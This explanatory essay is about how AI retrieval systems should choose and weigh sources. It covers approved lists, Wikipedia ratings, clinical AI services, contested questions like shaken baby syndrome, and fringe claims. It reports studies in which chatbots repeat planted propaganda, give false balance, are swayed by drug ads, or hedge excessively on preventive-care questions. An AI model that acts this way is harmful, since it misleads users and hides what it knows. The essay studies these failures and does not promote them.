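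Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the search had no better page to find. Checking whether sources agree doesn't help when there is only one. Einarsson and colleagues describe the same weakness in political questions. They cite a 2025 audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the answers tested, and later research that attributes this mainly to "data voids", questions on which few authoritative pages exist. Small languages have many data voids. With an approved list, the system would have had nothing to report about Germain, which was the right answer.

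A single trivial claim doesn't show how often this happens, but the motive is common enough. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentions a study of questions about the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog that ranked the company first. He adds that someone who finds such a page through a search engine can at least see who wrote it.

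Gizmodo later found that Google's answer had changed and that ChatGPT seemed to have stopped repeating the claim. By then, the international press had covered the story. Most false pages never get that attention, so fixing claims one at a time can't replace a rule about sources.

### How Wikipedia rates its sources

Wikipedia has the best-documented system for rating sources. An editor opens a formal discussion on a public noticeboard, other editors argue over the source's record, and someone closes the discussion with a written summary of what the group decided. *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 430* (2024) contains one such discussion, about websites owned by the media company Red Ventures. Editors had four options: generally reliable, additional considerations, generally unreliable, or deprecate.

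Deprecation on Wikipedia is a strong warning but not a complete ban. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page explains that software typically removes links to a deprecated source when unregistered users or new accounts add them. More established editors see a warning, which they can dismiss. Editors can usually still cite a deprecated source's own pages as evidence of its opinions. Each entry on the page has a short reason and links to the discussions behind it. For example, editors deprecated the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, in 2017 for poor fact-checking and fabrication, then reconsidered and confirmed the decision in 2019.

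Ratings can also vary with the subject or the date. Editors rate the technology site CNET separately for three periods, because its standards fell after a change of owner and fell further when it began publishing articles written by AI. A retrieval system that stores one number for each domain can't represent these differences.

Wikipedia's source ratings would be easy to misread if a developer copied them into a retrieval system. Editors mostly discuss sources that other editors keep trying to use, so a site's absence from the list is not evidence that it is reliable. Wikipedia also has a separate blacklist, which stops editors from saving links to a site, and a site can be on it for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Editors blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, over evidence that it planned to expose editors' identities. They also deprecated it for promoting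 disinformation, but a program that used only the blacklist would treat a security measure as a judgement about reliability.

Wikipedia has stricter rules for medicine. According to The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, most sources must be secondary, meaning they review other people's research, and no more than about five years old. Wiki Education, which trains students to edit, tells them to avoid nearly all medical journal papers except reviews, even papers by top researchers in top journals. In 2023, editors blacklisted Healthline, a popular health site, because they found that its articles, many of them by freelancers without medical expertise, were often wrong.

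The medical rule is close to the general-acceptance test. In the blood-thinner example, it would exclude the new randomised trial, while the company-funded review would at least be the right type of source. The rule suits an encyclopedia, whose readers expect established knowledge. It works less well for an AI assistant, because a user may ask about the trial by name and the assistant can't answer without reading it.

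### Clinical services with restricted sources

Doctors can already use AI systems that search selected medical literature instead of the whole web. Two large services differ in how they choose their sources and fund their work.

UpToDate Expert AI draws "exclusively" on UpToDate, a medical reference work, and links each answer to the relevant topic, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*. Hospitals and individual clinicians pay by subscription. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical intelligence for the entire care continuum* describes how authors and specialist editors assess relevant new studies and revise the topics. Peer reviewers then check the text, and a separate editor confirms how strongly the evidence supports each recommendation. The company reports having more than 7,600 authors and editors, names those responsible for each topic, and invites subscribers to send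 corrections.

Unlike the Icelandic archive, this curated corpus has an active staff. Its main risk is that every answer depends on one publisher's interpretation. If a topic's writers misjudge a trial, the AI system has no other source that might reveal the mistake.

OpenEvidence searches much more widely and is free to health professionals. The company says the service searches tens of millions of documents and covers its costs with advertising. It also has agreements with publishers, one of which gives it everything that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and its sister publications have published since 1990. Its terms of use, dated May 2025, mention a similar agreement with *JAMA*, another leading medical journal, and list "sponsored programs" among the platform's contents.

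In its advertising policy, last updated in August 2024, OpenEvidence promises that advertisers cannot influence answers and that the advertising and answering systems are entirely unconnected. This separation matters more than labelling the advertisements. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 AI models on 33 cases written by physicians, in which a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenEvidence's answers could be biased in the same way if its advertisements reached the answering system. The company says they never do, so the test doesn't show that its answers are biased, but it reserves the right to change its policy at any time.

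Outsiders have trouble checking the promise. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian whose job includes assessing sources. She could not use the service because she lacked the identification number that American clinicians have, so she couldn't assess its sources for the doctors who asked her about it.

The service's choices now affect a large part of American medicine. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in *JAMA*, reports that more than 950,000 American clinicians asked the service 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. The study measured use, not accuracy. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the company. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company began offering hospitals free integration with their patient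 record systems in December 2026.

### What AI developers publish

The leading developers' documents on model behaviour are much less specific about sources. Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves the weighting of search results to separate guidance that Anthropic may provide, and the "No Authority" rule in OpenAI's Model Spec applies to instructions, not facts.

General principles are sensible for a model that answers questions on every subject, because no developer could write a good source list covering superconductors, Icelandic fishing and blood thinners. But if the operator doesn't choose specific sources, the choice depends on the company that runs the search and on whatever tendencies the model acquired in training.

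Einarsson and colleagues published their whole prompt, including every listed domain, so anyone can see that RÚV was missing from the list and argue that it should be added. If the same preference were hidden inside a ranking program, a critic would have to infer it from thousands of answers.

### Who should decide

A developer can enforce a list across every service built on its search tool, and it sees attempts at manipulation that a single operator would miss. But its mistakes also affect all of those services, and it may have advertising or licensing deals with some of the sources it is judging.

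A public body answers to voters, but it may have a stake in the question. Iceland's foreign ministry paid for the trial while the government was asking voters to approve new talks with the EU. According to Einarsson and colleagues, the ministry had no part in the evaluation. Still, a ministry that could edit the list of trusted outlets before a referendum might be tempted to use it to influence the answers.

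Professions know their own literature best, so medicine's guideline panels are an obvious place to start when building a list of approved medical sources. But the bite-mark cases show the danger of letting a profession judge its own reliability. The list's editors should therefore include statisticians and pharmacologists as well as the specialists who provide the treatment.

Users know what they need an answer for, so someone who wants to know what anti-EU campaigners are arguing should be able to search their websites. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users choose which domains a question may draw on, though they note that few mainstream systems offer this. The option is useful but would make a poor default, because people who need to ask about a subject are often badly placed to choose its sources. This is true even of professionals. In the *JAMA* study, 35% to 88% of doctors'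 questions, depending on specialty, were outside their own field.

These powers can be divided among different parties. A panel drawn from a profession and its neighbouring fields could propose the sources for factual questions in its subject. The operator would publish and enforce the list, and users could search beyond it as long as the system identified any unlisted sources in its answer. Someone other than the operator should make the final decision on complaints about the list.

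### What a fair listing process needs

A decision to list or exclude a source should come with reasons specific enough to dispute. If the reason is "published four false claims about vaccines and corrected none" rather than "untrustworthy", the publisher can respond to it, and the operator has a reason to restore the site if its record improves. The reason should also specify the use it applies to. One Icelandic reviewer flagged a page when it was used as evidence of facts, but wrote that the same page was very appropriate in an answer about what people were saying.

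The operator should notify the publisher, ideally before the decision takes effect. Courts hear both sides before excluding an expert, but the steps on Wikipedia's page don't include telling the publisher that a discussion has begun. An operator can't write to the owner of every website, so it could notify publishers of individual decisions about them and provide a page where anyone can look up an automatic rating. If intruders have taken over a site, the operator should remove it immediately and hear the owner afterwards.

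Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear appeals, and readers must be able to bring them. Publishers will complain when an operator excludes them, but they have no reason to complain when it includes a source that flatters them. If only publishers can appeal, the list will tend to become more lenient over time, and the publishers with the most money will do most of the appealing. The operator should also review entries on a schedule, without waiting for an appeal, because federal judges seldom raised a problem with an expert unless a party objected.

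Finally, the operator should keep a public record of dated versions of the list, so that a researcher who finds a bad answer from March can see which sources the list included then. Publishing the list and the reasons for it would help people who want to manipulate the system, but the operator can do so without revealing how it detects fake sites. Independent specialists like Kraft most need access to the record.

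A small operator would not have the staff time to do all of this for thousands of sites. It could instead adopt a list that a professional body maintains and publish only its own additions and removals.

### The objection that this is editorial control

Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, and they doubt that AI providers should judge which sources to trust. The objection is serious, particularly in politics, where judging a source's reliability can easily turn into judging its opinions.

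In the researchers' own trial, reviewers often objected that a source was partisan, and the outlets they flagged included the only two in the survey data whose audiences leaned nationalist. The researchers had asked the reviewers to judge sources by editorial standards, not political position, but they accept that the reviewers, as specialists in EU affairs, may have had views of their own. The flagged outlets may well have been less reliable, and the wider public also rated them as less independent. But a partisan outlet can report a fishing quota correctly, and nobody checked whether the flagged outlets made more factual errors than the others.

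The usual reply is that a retrieval system cannot avoid making editorial choices. It has room for a limited number of passages, so a program always selects which to leave out. The main Icelandic run left out RÚV, though no one chose to exclude it. A published list at least lets people see and contest such choices.

This reply rebuts the idea that an unrestricted web search is neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular list or address the worry about concentration. Readers who dislike a newspaper's editorial choices can buy another paper, but one developer's list could govern thousands of services that look independent of each other. Developers should therefore let operators replace the default list, and operators should exclude sources only on factual questions where a source's record can be checked. A campaign website may be poor evidence about fishing quotas but the best evidence of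 what the campaign is telling voters. If the list records that distinction, the system can quote the campaign and take the quota from the official figures.

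## Questions on which experts disagree

An approved list determines which sources a system may use, but two approved sources can contradict each other. A paediatric society and an engineering journal might both qualify for the list, yet disagree about whether shaking a baby, without hitting its head, can cause a severe brain injury. The operator needs a rule for what to tell the reader, and the right rule depends on why the sources disagree.

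### What makes a question contested

A question is contested when qualified experts are divided on it after considering the same evidence. Search results can look similarly divided when outsiders reject a settled answer, when nobody has enough evidence to answer, or when people agree on the facts but want different things.

Whether childhood vaccines are linked to autism is a settled question that outsiders dispute. Claims of a link appear on many web pages, but the researchers who study the question overwhelmingly reject them, and political disputes over US vaccine policy don't change that.

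Specialists may all agree that nobody yet knows the answer to a question. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades screening tests and other preventive care, gives an "I" grade when the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, collected all 142 recommendations on the panel's website in May 2025, and 58 of them had this grade.

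Another eight had a "C", which means that the benefit is small and the choice should depend on the doctor's judgement and the patient's wishes. Two patients who accept the same estimate of the benefit can reasonably choose differently, because they may disagree about how much inconvenience it is worth. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

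The other 76 recommendations were clearly for or against something. None of the panel's five grades means that experts are divided, so a program can't identify a contested question from the grade alone.

### Shaken baby syndrome and the fields that count

Doctors call brain injuries that someone inflicts on a young child abusive head trauma. Paediatricians now treat shaken baby syndrome, the older name, as one form of it. They often see three findings together: bleeding between the skull and the brain, bleeding in the retinas, and disturbed brain function. Experts disagree about whether shaking alone can produce all three.

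In *State v. Darryl Nieves* (2025), two fathers faced charges after their infant sons showed these findings. Dr. Gladibel Medina was prepared to testify in both cases that shaking was the only explanation. On 20 November 2025, the New Jersey Supreme Court excluded her testimony by six votes to one. The justices applied *Frye* because the case began before the state's criminal courts switched to the *Daubert* factors. They held that the prosecution had not shown that researchers in biomechanics (the study of forces on the body) generally accept the claim that shaking without impact causes the three findings.

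The result depended on which fields the justices counted. They accepted that many doctors support the diagnosis. But the doctors who proposed the theory in the 1970s had relied on a 1968 experiment in which Ayub Ommaya, a neurosurgeon, put monkeys through simulated car crashes at 30 miles per hour. In 2002 Ommaya himself criticised how others had used it. The majority concluded that biomechanics was also a relevant field, and that the prosecution had to show acceptance in both medicine and biomechanics. It had called no engineer and had conceded that engineers disagree about shaking alone.

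Justice Rachel Wainer Apter objected in her dissent that the majority's decision gave a few engineers a veto over every major medical society. She also pointed out that a French pathologist had described brain bleeding in maltreated infants in 1860, which is a good answer to the majority's claim that the diagnosis comes entirely from biomechanics. Biomechanics is still relevant, though, because whether an adult can shake a baby hard enough to cause these injuries is partly a question about force.

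A retrieval program that counted official positions would favor the dissent. Wainer Apter lists 15 professional societies that endorsed a 2018 consensus statement supporting the diagnosis, and no engineering body has issued a statement against the diagnosis. But all 15 societies endorsed the same document, and nine represent radiologists, so their endorsements are not 15 independent assessments. The main American body for biomedical engineering has taken no position, and the majority noted that this body's consensus statements concern research funding. A program that treated the lack of a position as agreement would miss the disagreement among engineers.

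A rule requiring support from a neighbouring field would have kept out bite-mark comparison, but it is too strict here because it would also exclude the view of nearly every doctor who treats these children. The majority refused to give a field partial weight because it saw no workable way for a jury to do so. A retrieval system has an easier option because it can report the view of experts in each field. When a claim has wide support in one relevant field but not in another, the system should disclose the split rather than exclude the claim.

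The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of fields. The 2018 statement said there was no controversy about the medical validity of abusive head trauma. The majority considered a narrower question, whether shaking without impact can cause the three findings. Both could be right, since even the defence experts agreed that shaking can injure a baby.

News coverage can blur the difference. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Bans ‘Shaken Baby Syndrome’ Evidence in Nationwide First* has a much broader title than the ruling supports, since prosecutors may still present physical evidence of abuse and may try again under *Daubert* if new research appears. In September 2026 an Ontario appeal court acquitted Jennifer Gaskin, whom a lower court had convicted of manslaughter after her infant son died. *How has medical understanding of 'shaken baby syndrome' evolved?* (Alberga, 2026) quotes the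 judges' reference to "the discredited 'shaken baby syndrome'" as the cause of death. If a system retrieved only these two reports, its answer would probably be that doctors had abandoned the diagnosis.

### What counts as a test

The reliability factors don't avoid the problem, because the two sides also disagree about what counts as a test. Nobody can ethically shake a live infant for research, so researchers rely on substitutes. The New Jersey Supreme Court justices argued over these:

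| Evidence | Result | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dolls (1987) | Shaking alone fell short of the estimated injury level | A hinged neck moved only forwards and backwards |
| A doll with a more flexible neck (2017) | Peak acceleration was about ten times higher | Nobody knows what level injures an infant |
| Nine anaesthetised lambs (2012) | Three died within hours of being shaken | Lambs are not infants |
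| Confessions | Carers said they had only shaken the child | Some may be false, or leave out a blow |
| Witnessed shaking (2022) | Children had bleeding around the brain and in the retinas | A witness may have missed an impact |

The majority agreed with the trial judge that no test showed a person could produce the necessary force. Wainer Apter replied that nobody knows how much force is necessary. Her reply seriously weakens the doll experiments as evidence that shaking is harmless, but it also means the 2017 doll experiment can't show that shaking is enough. The lamb experiments come closer to a direct test, but the injuries she describes in the lambs are damaged nerve fibres and retinas, not bleeding between the skull and brain.

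An error rate would help, but measuring one requires cases in which researchers know independently what happened to the child. Such cases come mainly from confessions and eyewitnesses. The diagnosis has some support under the testing factor if a program counts these accounts as tests, but it fails if the program requires controlled experiments. Wainer Apter argues that the stricter standard would rule out most of medicine, since no randomised trial has validated the criteria for diagnosing migraine either. She is right about ordinary treatment, but a court has reason to require more evidence than a clinic does, because a mistaken diagnosis in these cases can send a parent to prison.

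Michigan's highest court, by contrast, held in *People v. Lemons* (2024) that the trial judge should have let a biomechanical engineer testify for the defence. Applying a rule similar to *Daubert*, it treated the experts' disagreement as a matter of weight, so a new jury could hear both sides. The cases aren't exactly comparable, because the Michigan justices were deciding whether to admit a defence expert, while those in New Jersey were deciding whether to exclude the prosecution's. In *New Jersey Supreme Court opinion*, the State Appellate Defender Office urges lawyers to cite *Nieves*, so they may yet ask Michigan's courts to go further. *Lemons* is the better model for a retrieval system, since a reader who sees both bodies of evidence can at least tell that the fields differ.

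### How chatbots handle settled and uncertain questions

Chatbots often make the opposite mistake, known as false balance, of presenting a settled question as if experts were evenly divided. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues looked for such problems in an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), the experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, with 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

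The chatbots often gave "false balance between scientific and non-scientific information", according to the researchers quoted in Ticong's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* (2026). When the researchers asked for options better than chemotherapy, chatbots often gave a brief warning and then listed herbal medicine, acupuncture and special diets (Particle.news, *Audit Finds Health Chatbots Frequently Mislead on Medical Advice*).

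The researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, according to the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, so the 49.6% is not an error rate for everyday use. Open questions produced 40 highly problematic answers and closed questions nine, from 125 of each. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that open questions usually called for a list, and a single bad item could make the whole list problematic, so part of that gap may come from the format.

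Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Vaccines and cancer have large literatures and firm official guidance, which probably helped. All five chatbots have changed a good deal since February 2025, so the audit is better evidence that chatbots make this type of mistake than of how often current models make it.

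In a study that included newer models, Johnson and Gaissmaier measured something closer to excessive caution. They asked 28 models in 2025 and ten in 2026 about each of the task force's 142 recommendations, such as whether a 70-year-old man who had smoked should have screening for a swollen abdominal artery. The 2025 models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 2026 models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, classified 98% of the 2025 answers and 84.7% of the 2026 answers as equivocating.

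Those figures exaggerate how evasive the models were. The category included answers that encouraged the user to consult someone or look for more information, as a doctor might after giving clear advice. Each question also included a statement that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice". When Johnson and Gaissmaier removed that statement in 2026, the figure fell to 50.8%.

In 2026 the models' advice agreed with the task force on 94.9% of tests involving a grade C but only 40.7% of those involving an I. An answer that mentions some benefits and leaves the decision to the patient will match a C, even if the model hedges about everything. To match an I, the model must tell the user that the evidence is insufficient, and the models usually failed to do this. They were also often vague where the task force was definite.

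With newer models, the highest overall agreement with the panel rose from 66.9% in 2025 to 87.8% in 2026 (Claude Opus 4.8). GPT-5.5 reached 96.0% when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. When Johnson and Gaissmaier asked GPT-5.5 for the grade instead of advice, it matched the panel 94.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% for its ordinary advice. GPT-5.5 evidently had relevant knowledge that its advice did not convey. An operator could therefore have the model classify the evidence before writing the answer.

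### Scoring an answer against conflicting documents

Neither study tested what a model does when its retrieved documents disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a measure for this in June 2026. A language model splits an answer into separate claims, then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims that have at least one document on each side. The other takes this ratio for each claim and averages it over the whole answer:

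contradiction ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a system retrieves three medical pages that accept shaking alone as a cause and one engineering paper that disputes it. If the answer flatly states that shaking alone can cause the injuries, the ratio for that claim is 1/4. If it states that medical societies accept this but engineers dispute it, each document supports part of the claim, which Liu and colleagues count as support, so the ratio falls to 0.

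The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label whether documents conflicted, and the labels were correct in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. Getting models to write better answers was harder. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B each wrote reports on 100 subjects from conflicting web pages. Without special instructions, 51% to 54% of their claims were in conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge and to attribute each view lowered the figure for GPT-5.4 Mini from 51.3% to 50.2% but raised it for Qwen3 from 53.9% to 55.8%.

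Some of this failure may come from the measure. If a report attributes one view to doctors and the opposite view to engineers in separate sentences, the program may extract two claims and count both as conflicts. An answer that describes the disagreement well can therefore lose points.

Telling a model about the conflicts helped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The open model gpt-oss-20b answered 82.6% correctly with retrieved documents and 85.03% after it saw the conflicts and tried again. When it also judged how trustworthy each document was, accuracy rose only to 85.19%. This was a preliminary test of one model's own judgement of which documents to trust, so it doesn't show that a carefully built list or set of priors would add as little.

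Apart from that test, Liu and colleagues treat every document equally, a limitation they acknowledge. Equal treatment can lead to serious false balance. If one of ten retrieved pages blames vaccines for autism, a plain denial counts as a conflicting claim, and the model can improve its score by hedging. An operator should therefore apply the rules for admitting sources first, then look for conflicts only among the admitted documents.

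### Choosing what to tell the reader

A system can choose a side, report how the experts divide, set out each view with its evidence, or decline to answer.

The system should take a side on a settled question. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, it should plainly say no and, if they have read otherwise, explain why specialists reject the claim. It can also be definite about practical points that both sides of a contested question accept. In *Nieves*, a defence expert, Julie Mack, agreed that shaking is dangerous and that the hospital was right to report possible abuse, although she disputed that the findings proved abuse. If a parent asks about shaking a crying baby, the system should therefore warn them of the danger without describing the doll experiments.

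When someone wants to know where experts stand on a contested question, the system should report the division and its size, though the size is often hard to measure. Wainer Apter inferred that the 2018 statement represents at least tens of thousands of clinicians, partly because the American Academy of Pediatrics alone has 67,000 members. The Academy's members could comment on the draft, but a member who didn't comment hasn't voted for it. A system should give a percentage only if somebody has surveyed the experts. Otherwise it can name the fields and bodies on each side.

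A lawyer or doctor who has to act on the disagreement needs to know each view and the evidence for it, which a count of experts would leave out. The system can provide this in a few sentences. If asked whether shaking alone can cause the three findings, it might explain that medical societies accept that it can, mainly because of clinical experience and cases in which someone confessed to shaking or witnessed it. It would add that biomechanics researchers disagree among themselves, that measurements from shaken dolls have often fallen below the levels estimated to cause injury, and that nobody has established the true level for infants.

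When the dispute is about values, the system should give the likely benefits and harms and leave the choice to the user. For a grade C screening test, that means reporting how many people the test helps and how much worry or further testing it causes.

An AI system should decline to answer when there is too little evidence or its search found nothing reliable, and it should say which. If researchers haven't done the necessary studies, more searching won't help, but if the search failed, the user may find an answer elsewhere. The system shouldn't decline just because experts disagree, since those on both sides have evidence the user could use.

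The system sometimes cannot tell whether a question is settled or contested. If it presents a contested question as settled, it can hide doubts that matter to someone accused of a crime. A cancer patient may delay treatment that works if the system presents a settled question as contested. A cautious default is to give the position of the recognised bodies first, then state who disagrees, their expertise and which part of the claim they dispute.

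## Fringe claims and new discoveries

Stating the recognised bodies' position first and then the dissent works well when the dissenters are a sizeable group of engineers, but it is harder to apply to a claim that hardly anyone supports. A fringe claim is one that nearly all experts in the relevant field reject or ignore, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. A minority claim is one that a small number of qualified experts support, such as some of the rival explanations of high-temperature superconductivity. A new claim is one that experts have not had time to assess. A program that counts guidelines and reviews gives all three kinds of claim a low score.

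To tell a fringe claim from a new discovery, the program has to determine why the claim's score is low. It can check when the claim first appeared, whether specialists have responded, and whether its supporters work in a relevant field. But a promoter can republish an old claim as if it were new, so the program should also search for earlier versions. Experts ignore many claims without testing them, so ten years of silence is weaker evidence against a claim than a failed attempt to repeat the result. It is still some evidence, because a promising idea usually attracts some interest.

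### Two errors and a base rate

A system can err by repeating a false fringe claim or by suppressing a true one. A stricter filter makes the first error less common and the second more common. How often each happens also depends on the base rate, the share of fringe claims that are true.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fringe claims are true, and that a filter passes 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones:

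| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| False claims | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All claims | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The filter is useful because it raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 7.5% (8/107). But a system that relied on every claim that passed would be wrong 99 times out of 107.

The operator would need a filter that lets through only 8 of the 990 false claims, or 0.8% instead of 10%, to make a passing claim as likely to be true as false. Repeating the check also helps if the repeats are independent. A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 6.4 true claims and 9.9 false ones, which raises the probability that a passing claim is true to 39%. A third would raise it to 84%, but the system would have lost about half of the true claims.

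The base rate matters as much as the filter. If 300 of 1,000 new findings from competent laboratories are true, the same filter passes 240 true findings and 70 false ones, so a passing finding is 77% likely to be true. An operator who treats new trials and fringe claims as one category will therefore be too strict with the trials or too lenient with the fringe claims. These figures are illustrative, and in most fields nobody knows the real base rate.

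A claim with a 7.5% probability of being true is far too unlikely for a system to rely on, for instance by telling a patient that a supplement cures cancer. The probability may be high enough for the system to mention the claim, provided that the answer describes it as unproven. If a user asks about a fringe claim by name, the system should always discuss it, even if it failed the filter, because the user has already heard of it and needs to know what experts think. If the user asks a general question, mentioning every claim that passed would show readers 99 false claims for every 8 true ones, and some readers will remember the claim but forget the warning.

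Even a small probability of harm can justify a precaution that has little downside. Suppose the filter passes a claim that a herbal remedy causes bleeding in people who take blood thinners. Avoiding the remedy makes sense if the bleeding would be more than about 12 times as bad as going without the remedy (99 ÷ 8 ≈ 12.4). A system could reasonably mention this warning to a patient while leaving out an equally doubtful claim about a cure.

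### Stomach ulcers and cold fusion

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach and duodenal ulcers on excess acid, often brought on by stress. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, at a hospital in Perth, Australia, suspected a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. In 1984 they reported in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, that nearly all the ulcer patients among the 100 people they examined had the bacterium. This did not establish that the bacterium caused ulcers, because ulcers might have made the stomach easier to infect. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

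Better evidence came in 1988 from a trial of 100 patients who had an ulcer and the infection. Ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients whose infection persisted and 21% of those whose infection cleared. The researchers assigned the treatments at random, but this comparison groups patients by whether their infection cleared, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than a comparison of the treatments themselves. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

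On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two respected electrochemists, announced at the University of Utah that they had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and obtained more heat than chemistry could explain. They attributed the heat to cold fusion, meaning nuclear fusion near room temperature, and a peer-reviewed journal published their paper within weeks. In April thousands of chemists welcomed Pons enthusiastically at a meeting in Dallas. Physicists objected that fusion producing even one watt should release about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone in the room. A team at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector had been reacting to heat. Several large laboratories tried the experiment and found no evidence of fusion, and in November a US Department of Energy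 panel concluded that the evidence for cold fusion was not convincing.

The two court tests, applied at each date, would probably have given these results:

| Date | Claim | General acceptance | Reliability factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Bacteria cause ulcers | Exclude | Admit only that the two occur together |
| 1988 | Bacteria cause ulcers | Exclude | Admit, with a note that one trial is not enough |
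| 1994 | Bacteria cause ulcers | Admit | Admit |
| April 1989 | Fusion in a jar | Exclude if physicists count, unclear if only chemists do | Exclude for lack of controls and replication |
| November 1989 | Fusion in a jar | Exclude | Exclude |

The reliability factors do better than general acceptance here, since they would have admitted the ulcer claim about six years sooner without admitting cold fusion. But this result depends on applying them carefully. In April 1989, a program that looked only for a peer-reviewed paper by well-qualified scientists would have found one for cold fusion. To reject the claim, it would have had to detect that Fleischmann and Pons had not reported a proper comparison with ordinary water. The decisive facts are also easy to pick out once the outcome is known.

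Arguing from the ulcer story alone will make the filter too lenient, because people remember Marshall and Warren for being right and forget the many hospital doctors whose bold theories came to nothing. The filter will be too strict if the only example is cold fusion. A fair estimate would take every claim that a field's main bodies had rejected or ignored in some past year and count how many later proved true. The ulcer claim is also a poor example of a fringe claim. In 1984 it was new rather than fringe, since it came from hospital doctors, appeared in a leading journal and made a prediction that others could test within a year.

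### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Doctors needed years to test the ulcer claim, but a computer can check some mathematical claims in a day. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science for more than two decades.

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the task is to determine whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, about a million for 20 variables and a billion for 30. Programmers had found faster methods than trying them all, but the running time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

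Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, called the hypothesis "widely believed" in a draft from about 2024, which he published unchanged in the post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One of his reasons was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, though he noted that this is not mathematical evidence.

Researchers were less confident in the hypothesis than its popularity might suggest. In a 2012 lecture, Impagliazzo put the chance that it was true at about "a fair coin flip". In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that researchers could not be completely confident in the strong version, though he thought they were unlikely to disprove it soon. A program that counted papers using the hypothesis would have misclassified a useful assumption as an established fact.

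On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n × log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. Dividing the exponent by n gives log log n / √log n. With base-2 logarithms, this is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and about 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. It therefore eventually falls below any positive constant c that a defender of the exponential time hypothesis might propose.

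OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check establishes that the proof leads to the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the announcement claims. Szeider did this the next day in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that by 28 October Anthropic had released its own refutation and two researchers had posted simpler proofs. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

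The general-acceptance test would have excluded the refutation on the day it appeared. A system using the reliability factors could have admitted it as soon as someone had run the proof checker and read the statement. Experts responded quickly, but older textbooks and papers still present the hypothesis as a standard assumption, and Fortnow calls a new book on the subject, co-written by Gasarch, "badly timed". A program that measures acceptance from reference works therefore measures what experts thought when they wrote those works.

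A check this reliable also changes the base-rate calculation. If 10 of 1,000 claims are true, and the check passes 80% of true claims and one in 10,000 false ones, then on average it will pass 8 true claims and about 0.1 false ones. A claim that passes is then about 99% likely to be true, even though 99% of the original claims were false. The usual argument for deferring to experts is that outsiders cannot check their work. Where a machine can check it, an operator should let the result override the count of accepted sources.

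The system then has to work out what follows from the refutation. Researchers had proved many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, problem X has no fast algorithm". Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to think that X is hard, although it may be. Computational Complexity points out that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A system should keep the papers containing these proofs and add that their assumption has failed.

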